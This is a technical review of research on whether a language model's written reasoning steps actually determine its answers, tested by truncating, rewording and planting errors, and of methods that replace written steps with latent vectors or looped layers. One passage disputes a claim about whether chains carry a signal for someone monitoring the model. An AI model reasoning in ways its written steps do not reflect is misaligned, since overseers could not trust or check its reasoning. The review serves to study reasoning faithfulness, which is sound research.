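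## How can one tell whether written steps carry the answer?

To find out whether written steps affect a model's answer, researchers change the steps and check whether the answer changes. A step is load-bearing if changing or removing it changes the answer, and decorative if the answer stays the same. The same step can be load-bearing in one experiment and decorative in another, because the labels depend on the test. A probe can reveal which answer a model leans towards before it writes anything, but not whether the writing affects the final answer.

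### Cutting, rewording and planting mistakes

Lanham and colleagues proposed the basic tests in 2023. They had a 175-billion-parameter assistant answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing about four sentences of reasoning before each answer.

The weakest test is to cut the chain of thought short. Lanham and colleagues cut each chain after each sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. If the answer matched the one after the full chain, the missing sentences had made no difference. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of science questions. This test measures only whether the model needed the sentences after the cut, so it can't show whether the model used the ones before it.

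Paraphrasing a chain of thought tests whether its exact wording matters. A chain could help the model through details that a human reader would overlook, such as punctuation or word choice. Lanham and colleagues had a second model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, and the tested model then wrote the rest. Accuracy hardly changed. The researchers didn't reword whole chains because the last sentences almost always state the answer, so the model would have given the same answer anyway.

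Planting a mistake in a step tests whether the answer depends on that step's content. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. Lanham and colleagues then used a second model to change the 24% to 20%. The tested model continued from there and got 6%, which wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%. Planted mistakes ranked the eight question sets in nearly the same order as truncation.

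A chain can affect answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, writing a chain raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point. Yet answers depended on the chain more for LogiQA than for any other set except AQuA.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies a blunter test to chains that don't mention a hint in the question. It replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. A changed answer shows that the model needed something in the chain, but not which step. The test also counts any change, including one to an arbitrary answer.

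### Continuing from a planted error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked more closely at how a model responds to a planted error. They started from 7,691 questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They changed one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain, deleted everything after it and had the model continue.

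Lanham and colleagues also let the model continue, but then asked for its answer in a separate turn. Jia and Mu took the answer from the continuation, which they say prevents the model from working it out again from the question. That claim seems too strong, since the model can still read the question as it continues.

They used seven kinds of edit. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer on GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (mostly recall) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of difficult reasoning tasks):

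| Edit to one step | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a number | 8.6% | – | – |
| Swap an operation, such as + for − | 2.6% | – | – |
| Assert a wrong answer confidently | – | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| Rule out the correct answer | – | 26.4% | 43.4% |
| Reverse a conclusion | – | 24.5% | 43.5% |
| Insert a misleading analogy | – | 20.5% | 41.3% |
| Deny a fact | – | 8.5% | 32.4% |

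Jia and Mu sorted the 21,238 continuations into three categories. Suppose an edit changes the step "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" to "She buys 7 more apples. Total = 5 + 7 = 12". The model ignores the error if it continues with "So she has 8 apples", corrects the error if it writes "Wait, the problem says 3, not 7", and follows the error if it writes "She now has 12 apples".

| Questions | Accuracy before editing | Ignored | Corrected | Followed |
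|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed errors more often on questions that were harder for it. It followed 33.5% of early errors, 27.4% of those in the middle and 22.5% of late ones. This is partly because an early error leaves more steps that can build on it.

### Difficulty or type of edit?

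GSM8K differed from the other two sets in both difficulty and the type of edit. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult counterpart to GSM8K. Gemma followed the errors this often:

| Type of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| In words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The share of cases in which the model followed the edit rose with difficulty, about 16-fold for numerical edits and threefold for edits in words. Jia and Mu's introduction compares 6.5% with 64.5%, but those figures come from different types of edit as well as different levels of difficulty. The size of the numerical error hardly mattered. On multistep arithmetic, the model followed the error in 68.1% of cases even when the number was off by only 1.

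Jia and Mu also fitted a regression to all their data, which attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit. The 0.8% understates the effect of the type of edit. On multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed numerical edits 46 percentage points more often than edits in words, but it followed numerical edits slightly less often when evaluating logical expressions and counting objects. The hardest level in the regression also contained only numerical edits, so the regression can't separate the effects of difficulty and type of edit there.

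The 29 subjects in MMLU give cleaner evidence because they share one question format and the same five edits. The model followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. Jia and Mu point out that subjects may also differ in other ways, such as how often they occurred in the training data.

### Ignored or corrected?

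It is much harder to tell whether a model ignored or corrected an error than whether it followed the error. Jia and Mu had another language model, Claude Haiku, judge which had happened in the continuations that ended in the right answer. Across four wordings of the instructions, the share judged as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Continuations that use the right number without commenting on the wrong one are ambiguous, because the model may have silently corrected the error or never used the edited step.

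Two people then independently labelled 500 continuations. They always agreed on whether the model had followed the error, but they labelled as "ignored" 86 of the 119 continuations that Jia and Mu had labelled "corrected". Corrections are therefore probably rarer than the table suggests.

The figure for BIG-Bench Hard may also be too high. The two people judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of 35 continuations from that set that the automatic rule had labelled as following it. The rule had misread answers given as words or letters. In a small random sample, the two people found that the model followed 24% of errors on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K. The three sets ranked in the same order as under the automatic rule, but the differences between them were smaller.

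### Other models

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the chains of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often each model followed the error, with its accuracy before editing in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
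| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed errors more often, which fits the idea that following errors depends on how hard the task is for the particular model. The distilled model followed few errors despite its low accuracy. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its own work.

The experiment's design could also explain the result. The distilled model writes a long block of reasoning and then a short solution, and Jia and Mu edited only the solution. The correct answer had probably already appeared in the reasoning block, so the model could take it from there. They also kept only solutions with at least four steps, which changed the mix of questions. Testing whether the model checks its reasoning would require planting errors inside the reasoning block.

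### Why a model ignores some wrong numbers and copies others

On GSM8K problems, Gemma-2-9B ignored 94.5% of the errors planted in the chains, while two of Liu's three small models usually copied a wrong last number. The edits were in different places. Liu's models had to answer right after the wrong number, so they only had to repeat it. Jia and Mu planted Gemma's errors no later than three quarters of the way through the chain. Gemma then wrote the remaining steps itself and could work out the right value again from the question and the correct earlier steps. Size probably explains part of the gap too, since Gemma-2-9B is several times larger than those three models, and the larger models Liu tested copied wrong numbers much less often.

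### What a planted error leaves open

A planted error is text that the model would probably not have written, which can distort a test. When Jia and Mu inserted a confident claim that the answer was some wrong number into Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K chains, the model wrote nothing more in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it took the claim as the final answer. Jia and Mu counted these cases as followed errors but left them out of their main comparison.

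One defense of unnatural edits is that models increasingly receive steps they didn't write, such as the output of a search tool or another model. The test is relevant to those settings, but it is weaker evidence about a chain the model wrote itself, where any errors are likely to be ones it finds plausible.

An ignored error also doesn't show that the original chain misrepresented the model's reasoning. A model may add 5 and 3 in its activations while also writing "5 + 3 = 8". If an experimenter changes the written sum, the model can still use its own result, even though the original text described the computation correctly. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their method can't rule this out, yet they conclude that on easy tasks the chain carries no signal for someone monitoring the model. That doesn't follow, because a chain can accurately describe how the model reached its answer without affecting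 that answer.

### A score for each step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure how much each step in a chain affects y, the answer the model gives after the full chain. For each step s, they cut the chain right after s, make the model answer at once and record the probability of y. They repeat this with s replaced by s′, a version of the step with each number changed by 1 to 3.

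A step may look unnecessary only because earlier steps already contain its result. Zhao and colleagues therefore make the comparison twice, once with the original earlier steps C and once with altered earlier steps C′. The score is the average of the two effects, ignoring their signs:

score(s) = ½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

For example, suppose that altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 when they are altered. The score is then ½ (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, decorative steps were common even in very large models:

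| Model | Parameters | Decorative steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion | nearly 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1 trillion | about 35% |
| Nemotron3-Super | 120 billion | nearly 30% |

A few steps had most of the influence. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, only 6.4% of the steps written by a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored above 0.3 for influence. Decorative steps, which barely affected the answer, were scattered among the influential ones. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, and some were checks of earlier work. In one chain, Nemotron3-Nano derived the expression cot x and then verified it, but altering the verification changed the probability of the answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

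The scores pick out steps that the model can do without. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's chains and had the model answer again, its accuracy stayed largely intact. Removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy. They also trained Nemotron3-Nano on its own shortened chains, and its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its chains shrank from 732 to 488 tokens. That is a reduction of one third. The paper claims 66%, which appears to be the share that remained.

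However, a low score can also mean that the model was still far from the answer. Suppose the second of 40 steps computes a number that every later step needs. If the model has to answer immediately after that step, it will probably fail whether the number is right or wrong. The probability of y is then close to zero in all four cases, and so is the score. The score compares immediate answers, so it misses any effect a step has through later steps. This would affect long, difficult problems most. It may be one reason later steps scored higher on average, even though Jia and Mu found that later errors had less effect.

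Redundancy is a problem for any test that changes one step at a time. In Dalton's experiments, the model wrote a carry in two places, and blocking one of them had little effect. Zhao and colleagues' second comparison reduces this problem by also altering the earlier steps, but only their numbers.

They also found a direction in the activations that affects whether a model uses a step. It is the difference between the average activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. Adding this direction at planted errors that the distilled Qwen model had ignored made its answer wrong in 55% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% when they added a random vector. The effect was weaker in Llama (17.6% against 3.5%).

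Jia and Mu had much less success when they added directions that distinguish cases where the model followed an error from other outcomes. Adding the main direction, even at the strongest setting, did not change the outcome of any continuation in which Gemma had ignored the error. The two experiments used different models and contrasts, and the results don't show which difference mattered.

### Changing activations instead of text

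Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with activation patching on the same problems. The prompt lists facts about invented names in the form "The r of X is Y", and answering the question requires chaining two to six of them. The model writes the name it reaches at each step, for example "Step 2: Grunkum", and then the final answer. For each step, they prepared a variant with one fact changed, so that the step yields a different name and leads to a different, known answer.

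They then replaced the activations at the written name with those from the variant and counted a success only if the model gave the variant's answer. This rules out cases in which the patch merely disrupted the model.

| Change | Qwen3-4B gives the variant's answer |
|---|---|
| Replace the name in the text | 88.2% |
| Patch activations at the written name (layer 8 of 36) | 76.9% |
| Patch activations at the fact in the prompt | 83% |
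| Patch activations at a random position | 11.3% |

The answer therefore depended on most of the written steps by either test. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its steps, by 11 percentage points overall and 20 on the shortest problems.

The difference may instead come from the patch. A text edit changes the name at every layer, but a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the token itself and in the lower layers, where later positions can still read it from the cache. This leftover copy could account for some of the missing 11 points, in which case patching would understate the model's reliance on the step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane note that the model receives different information in the two tests.

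The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps as the problems got longer. Patching produced the variant's answer in 68.4% of cases with two lookups and 29.7% with six, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. Jia and Mu found that chains matter more on harder tasks, but the two studies measure different things, so their results may not conflict. A model can fail to use a written step because it loses track of a long lookup, even if it doesn't already know the answer.

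In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) also patch activations, but they measure only how much the probability of the answer drops. They replace the activations at the reasoning text with activations from a run without that text, then do the same at random other positions. If a is the drop at the reasoning text and b is the drop elsewhere, their index for each layer is essentially (a − b) / (a + b), with negative values set to zero. An index near 0 means the reasoning text mattered no more than other text at that layer.

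The average index was low in all 11 models, ranging from 0.123 in a small Phi model to zero in Qwen3-4B. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, however, found that about three quarters of steps were load-bearing in Qwen3-4B. The zero is weak evidence that the model ignores its reasoning, because Sathyanarayanan and colleagues used only about 20 yes-or-no questions, and the reasoning text consisted of facts from the data set and a cue to think step by step, not the model's own writing. In another test, on common misconceptions, the only reasoning text was that cue.

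They ran the GSM8K test only on DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, where the index ranged from 0 to 0.87 across 20 problems. They also point out that the index could be low even if the model used the reasoning text, because attention may already have moved the information to other positions before the patched layer.

### Editing steps that determine the answer

In most of these tests, a good model should reject the edit, but *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where the model should accept it. The models first fill in a structure that fully determines the answer. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, a model marks each item on a weighted list as true or false, and the grade is the sum of the weights of the items marked true. If a teacher changes one mark, the grade should change by that item's weight.

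Researchers tested 12 models on four tasks, including fact-checking, checking statements against a table, and predicting a short program's output from a written trace of its variables. They measured how often a model's answer agreed with the structure it had written, and then how often it also agreed after the structure was edited. On three of the four tasks, the second figure was on average 18 to 23 percentage points lower.

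On the chemistry task, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave a grade that matched the edited marks 83% of the time. On the programming task, its answers matched its own trace 74% of the time and the edited trace only 17% of the time. It was given the program and the input, so it could probably work out the output without the trace. Qwen3-1.7B matched the edited trace more often (26%).

Much of the gap disappeared when the models passed the structure to an external tool that calculated the answer. Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that the difficulty of the calculation caused many of the failures. But using a tool also makes the answer depend on the structure by design, so the model only has to copy the edited version. On the programming task, however, they conclude that the larger models had bypassed the trace.

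Telling the models to trust the edited structure above all else helped inconsistently. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that follow the edits helped more on the chemistry task, raising the share of answers that agreed with the structure both before and after an edit from 52% to 73%. On fact-checking, that share stayed at about 30%.

### Large models on problems they can't solve without writing

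Larger models seem to depend less on their chains when they can already solve the problem without them. Lanham and colleagues found that writing a chain changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model on seven of eight question sets. They also tested sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, and found that writing a chain changed the answer more often on harder sums when model size was held fixed, and more often in smaller models when the sum was held fixed.

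If a model's reliance on its chain depends on how hard the problem is for that model, even a very large model should rely on its chain once the problem is hard enough. Two results give some support for this, though neither shows which steps carried the answer. Qwen3-32B needed its chain for He and colleagues' lists of shuffles, and Boppana and colleagues found little sign that DeepSeek-R1 settled early on its answers to the hard GPQA-Diamond questions.

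The step-by-step tests don't yet fill this gap. Jia and Mu tested no model above 9 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues tested models of up to a trillion parameters, but many MATH problems are probably easy for models of that size, and their score can miss early steps on the problems where the chain should matter most. The strongest commercial models are even harder to test because, as Somov and colleagues note, most don't give outsiders enough control over the reasoning text to edit it.

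## What replaces written steps in a model trained to reason without them?

A model that can give the same answer when many of its written steps are changed might learn to do without them. That would save time, since a chain of thought for multiplying two nine-digit numbers can take about 250 tokens. Researchers have tried training models to stop writing the steps, feeding vectors back into the model instead of tokens, and running the same layers several times.

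### Removing the steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with a model that had learned to write every step. They then deleted tokens from the beginning of the chain in stages and retrained the model after each deletion. They call this stepwise internalization. For 12 × 34 = 408, with all numbers written units digit first, the training text changes like this:

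| Stage | Text after "2 1 × 4 3 =" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 6 | = 8 0 4 |

Here "8 4" is 12 × 4 and "0 6 3" is 12 × 30. By stage 6 the model is given only the question and the answer, as in ordinary training, but it starts from weights that could already do the calculation with one more step written out.

They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters:

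| Digits in each number | Tokens in the full chain | Writes the chain | Chain internalized | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 9 | 246 | 100% | 99% | 0% |

On nine-digit numbers, the model that had internalized its reasoning steps was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote them out. On 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could no longer internalize all the steps.

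The training is fragile. Removing 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of eight made it fail on seven-digit numbers. Accuracy also collapsed permanently unless Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer's running statistics after each deletion and occasionally removed a few extra tokens in advance. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, only one solved the task.

Removing tokens from the end of the chain worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the early steps over the positions of the question, whereas the last steps depend on everything before them and must be computed in the few positions that remain.

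Gains on word problems were smaller and varied more between models. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 51% after internalizing them and 38% when trained on answers only. Phi-3 3.8B scored 74% with written steps and 31% after internalizing them, only three percentage points more than when trained on answers only.

The multiplication result is consistent with the limit on what one pass can compute. Multiplication is in TC⁰, and a network can compute all the single-digit products at once, rather than one after another as on paper, and then add them. The model also writes an answer of up to 18 digits, each of which goes back into the first layer. Ordinary training therefore fails because the model doesn't learn to multiply, even though it could. Larger models trained only on answers do better, and Deng and colleagues cite a study that taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of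 up to 14 digits by mixing short problems with long ones.

### One digit of a product

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) analyzed the smallest network they could train to do four-digit multiplication without written steps. It has two layers with four attention heads each. It solved all 1,000 test problems, while the same network trained only on answers solved fewer than 1%.

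Number the digits from the units upwards, so that the first number is a₃a₂a₁a₀, the second is b₃b₂b₁b₀, and the product has digits c₀ to c₇. Each column k of the product then involves four quantities:

sₖ = sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10, rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

The carry into column k is rₖ₋₁, and ĉₖ is the column's running total. For 4324 × 2139 = 9,249,036, the first three columns are:

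| Column | Products | Total with carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4×9 = 36 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| Tens | 2×9 + 4×3 = 30 | 33 | 3 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 3×9 + 2×3 + 4×1 = 37 | 40 | 0 | 4 |

The hundreds digit needs three products of its own and a carry that depends on three more. The network has only two layers in which to collect them, so it starts early. While it reads the second number and writes the first digits of the answer, heads in layer 1 fetch pairs of digits and leave the result in the residual stream at that position. When the network has to produce the hundreds digit, heads in layer 2 read from those positions:

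| Position read by layer 2 | Digits that layer 1 had fetched there |
|---|---|
| The 9 of 2139 | 3 and 9 |
| The 1 of 2139 | 2 and 3, 4 and 1 |
| The 6 in the answer | 2 and 9, 4 and 3 |

These are the three products that contribute to the hundreds digit and the two that contribute to the tens digit. Bai and colleagues call the pattern an attention tree, because each position read by layer 2 branches into the digits that layer 1 read. The only product missing is 4 × 9, which affects the hundreds digit only through the carry. Bai and colleagues suggest several ways the network might get that carry. The answer digit just written could also help, since the tens products add up to 30 and a written 3 implies that 3 was carried in.

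The evidence for the tree is attention patterns averaged over 1,000 problems, which don't prove that the network uses the stored products. Other tests are consistent with the tree. Changing one digit of the question changed the scores of the answer digits it should affect, including the middle ones, which was not true of the network trained only on answers. A linear probe also estimated the running total ĉₖ much more accurately in the successful network.

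### The geometry of the digits

When a layer 1 head puts a share α of its attention on one digit and the rest on another, its output is approximately

αA + (1 − α)B

where A and B are the vectors the head produces for the two digits. All the possible outputs together form what geometers call a Minkowski sum, the set of every A-point added to every B-point. Plotted in three dimensions, the outputs form ten clusters, one for each value of the first digit. Inside each cluster, the ten values of the second digit repeat the same shape on a smaller scale. The output therefore identifies the pair of digits, but adding vectors doesn't multiply 3 by 9. Later parts of the network presumably do that.

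In the last layer, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form a parallel one. Each digit sits directly across from the digit that differs from it by 5. This arrangement suits the task because a number's last digit depends only on whether the number is even and on its remainder after division by 5. Bai and colleagues found no such pattern in the network that failed.

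### Why ordinary training stalls

The network trained only on answers first learned c₀, c₁ and c₇, then c₂. It never learned c₃ to c₆. Errors on those four digits kept producing training signals, but the network stayed in a solution that lacked the connections needed to compute them. A network with 12 layers stalled in the same way, so the failure was not caused by too few layers.

To fix this, Bai and colleagues added a second training objective without giving the network any written steps. They attached a small linear readout to two heads in layer 2 and trained it to predict the running total ĉₖ at each answer digit. Accuracy rose to 99%. The network trained this way also built an attention tree, although one of its heads attended to all the required digits at once.

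One explanation for why models struggle to learn multiplication without written steps is that gradient descent doesn't find long-range dependencies by itself. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the layout of the digits instead. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. Both explanations can hold for a language model, because it receives its digits in a line. Training the model to track the running total fixes the problem, but only for multiplication, because somebody has to know that the running total is the useful quantity.

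### Feeding back a vector instead of a token

A model that has internalized its reasoning steps no longer writes any that it can read back. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a method in which the model feeds back vectors instead of words. After the model reads a marker following the question, it uses the last layer's output vector as the input at the next position, without turning it into a token. After a fixed number of these latent vectors, another marker returns the model to ordinary text.

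If a model has 12 layers and uses six latent vectors, a result can pass through 7 × 12 = 84 layers before the model starts its answer. Each vector can also hold far more information than a token, which holds about 17 bits.

Coconut is trained in stages as well. At each stage, latent vectors replace one more written step, and the training objective covers only the text that remains. Nothing requires a vector to resemble the step it replaced. The table shows accuracy for GPT-2, including versions trained with the same stages but without latent vectors. PrOntoQA and ProsQA are logic tests that involve following chains of category statements:

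| Training | GSM8K | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with an identical pause token in each slot | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing in the slots | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Latent vectors without stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

On the logic tests, the staged training produced nearly all the gain, and the vectors added almost nothing. On GSM8K, Coconut beat the pause tokens by 10 points, but written steps still scored higher.

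Hao and colleagues also argue that a latent vector can keep several branches of a search open at once. In one ProsQA problem, they made the model continue in words after its first latent vector, and the most likely next step had a probability of 0.33. After the second vector, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to a continuation of a different branch. This looks like a breadth-first search, but the model could equally have been uncertain at first and then become less so.

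*CODI* (2025) jointly trains one network as a teacher that writes out its reasoning and as a student that replaces the written reasoning with latent vectors. An additional objective pulls the student's activations just before the answer towards the teacher's.

### Do the latent vectors do the work?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B with six latent vectors each, then made them answer early. On the two logic tests, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent vectors as with all six. Models that wrote their steps needed 47% to 98% of those steps before their answers stopped changing. So if the latent models search for an answer, they must be able to do it while reading the question.

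On arithmetic word problems, the models did need some of the vectors. Converting the vectors into tokens through the output table often showed that they held intermediate results. One problem asks how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The most likely tokens for successive vectors included 30, 40 and 70, which are the two products and the total.

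When the model answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete valid solution in this way in 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, if starting numbers could come from the question. When the answer was wrong, they found one in 24% to 36% of cases. They found solutions to other problems only 2% to 8% of the time. They point out that finding a solution doesn't prove that the model used it.

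They also trained networks that could answer in three modes (directly, with written steps or with latent vectors), so every mode had the same training data. On arithmetic, the latent mode beat the direct one by 5.9 points in one of four networks. In the other three, it ranged from 0.9 points better to 2.4 points worse. The written mode beat the latent one in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. A network can therefore depend on its latent vectors, because it learned to compute with them, and still gain little over a network that learned to answer directly.

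Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, took latent vectors from one question and gave them to the model with another. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, and did the same with written steps:

| Model | Written steps, before → after swap | Latent vectors, before → after swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
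| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

Swapping the vectors hardly mattered. The contrast with swapped written chains is probably exaggerated, because a written chain usually states its conclusion, so a swapped one gives the model another question's answer to copy. The models had also learned to use latent vectors on PrOntoQA, and MMLU mostly tests recall. The result shows that latent vectors can go unused, but not that they go unused in arithmetic.

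*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite for models of up to 8 billion parameters. A linear map could reconstruct the written steps from the latent vectors, and changing the vectors affected the answers on GSM8K and other tests. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) cautions against drawing strong conclusions from either kind of result. A model may have readable vectors but still take its answer from the prompt, and a model that still answers correctly after its vectors are removed may have switched to another way of finding the answer.

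### Latent vectors on a long serial task

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) provides the strictest test of serial work. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer CODI network with six latent vectors on the polynomial task from the iteration-head experiments, using arithmetic modulo 50. Each state in this task is the previous state times the next item, plus 1.

A problem with two updates has one intermediate state. Liang and Pan could decode it at all six latent vectors using the output table and probes. When they changed an early item so that the network answered wrongly, then restored the correct activations at the marker before the first vector, accuracy returned to 100%, so the network had computed the state before it fed anything back. Information about the last item went directly from the question to the answer position, where the network combined it with the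 state.

With three updates, both intermediate states appeared. With four or more, only the last one or two did, even on lists with 31 updates. Varying the number of latent vectors from 1 to 20 didn't change this pattern. The network apparently didn't use the extra rounds to apply the rule more times.

It could still do well because arithmetic modulo 50 can lose information about earlier items. If the next item is 10, the states 3 and 8 both lead to 31, since 30 and 80 leave the same remainder when divided by 50. Of the 49 possible items, 29 share a factor with 50 and so merge some states. After a few such items, the early ones barely affect the answer, so a network can answer fairly well from the end of the list alone.

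A prime modulus such as 41 removes this shortcut because no two states merge and every item matters. Accuracy then fell sharply, and the last intermediate state could no longer be read. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task built from random functions, some of which merged states. Cabannes and colleagues' networks formed iteration heads on the polynomial task with another prime modulus, 11, but those networks wrote down every state.

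Liang and Pan's network is tiny, and they tested only CODI. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites work on CODI in which the vectors alternate between storing values and computing with them. This suggests CODI can learn a more orderly routine on some tasks.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends the vectors at the top of its stack back to the bottom and runs the same layers again before it produces a token. Unlike Coconut, it does this at every position. A result that first appears in a late layer is available to the early layers on the next loop.

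Shalev Merin tested this idea on Ouro, a family of open models that run their layers up to four times. When Ouro-1.4B answered GSM8K questions directly, its accuracy rose from 6.5% after one loop to 23% after four. Almost all of the gain came with the second loop, which also improved the model's results on tests without arithmetic, so the rise is weak evidence for a hidden chain of thought with one step per loop.

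Shalev Merin then looked for an unwritten subtotal, a + b, in problems that also involved a third number, c. Just before the last digit of the answer, the activations distinguished a + b from a − b according to the sign in the question. Copies of the inputs or a generic mixture of them couldn't fully explain this effect, but it was narrow and made up less than 1% of the variation left after removing those copies. The trace also couldn't be separated from the answer with c added back. Replacing it with the trace from another problem changed the digit in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. No running total was visible before the model read c, and it is unresolved whether Ouro uses such a subtotal.

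Failed probes are no better as evidence. In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-Step in Implicit Reasoning?* (2024), Yijiong Yu doubts that models work through the steps one at a time when they answer without writing them out. Shalev Merin lists the paper among studies that probe the position where the answer begins and take a failed probe as a sign that the model didn't compute the value. Such probes can miss even a digit copied from the question, so Yu's doubt needs support from another kind of test.

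### How far each replacement reaches

The table compares the four arrangements for a network with L layers:

| Arrangement | Layers a result can pass through before the answer | What carries the result | On longer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| T written tokens | About L × T | A token, plus the cache | The chain can grow with the problem |
| Internalized chain | L | Activations at existing positions | GPT-2 Small failed at 11 digits |
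| n latent vectors | L × (n + 1) | A full vector, plus the cache | CODI kept only the last states from four updates upwards |
| R loops | L × R | The full vector at every position | Not tested in the Ouro experiments |

Latent vectors and loops keep serial feedback by returning late results to the first layer. Stepwise internalization removes that feedback, except through the digits of the answer, and trains the network to make better use of its layers and of the positions in the question. This was enough for multiplication, where most of the work can run in parallel, but it shouldn't be enough for long lists of shuffles.

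The feedback in Coconut and Ouro is also limited. Six latent vectors or four loops amount to a deeper network, but its depth is still fixed, so it should fail on a long enough serial problem, just as a single pass does. To avoid this, the number of vectors would have to grow with the problem. This is possible in principle, since Hao and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when the latent vectors should stop, and it worked about as well as a fixed number. They used the fixed number in their main experiments.

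The replacements should have an advantage in capacity. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite proofs that a model that feeds back vectors can solve some problems, such as searching a graph, more efficiently than one that must write tokens. Their own models didn't show this advantage. Llama-3.2-1B scored 59.4% on arithmetic word problems with written steps, 56.0% with CODI and 35.7% with Coconut. A larger vector also doesn't help if the network can't compute its contents in one pass, which was the problem when Zhu and colleagues packed two grid cells into one vector.

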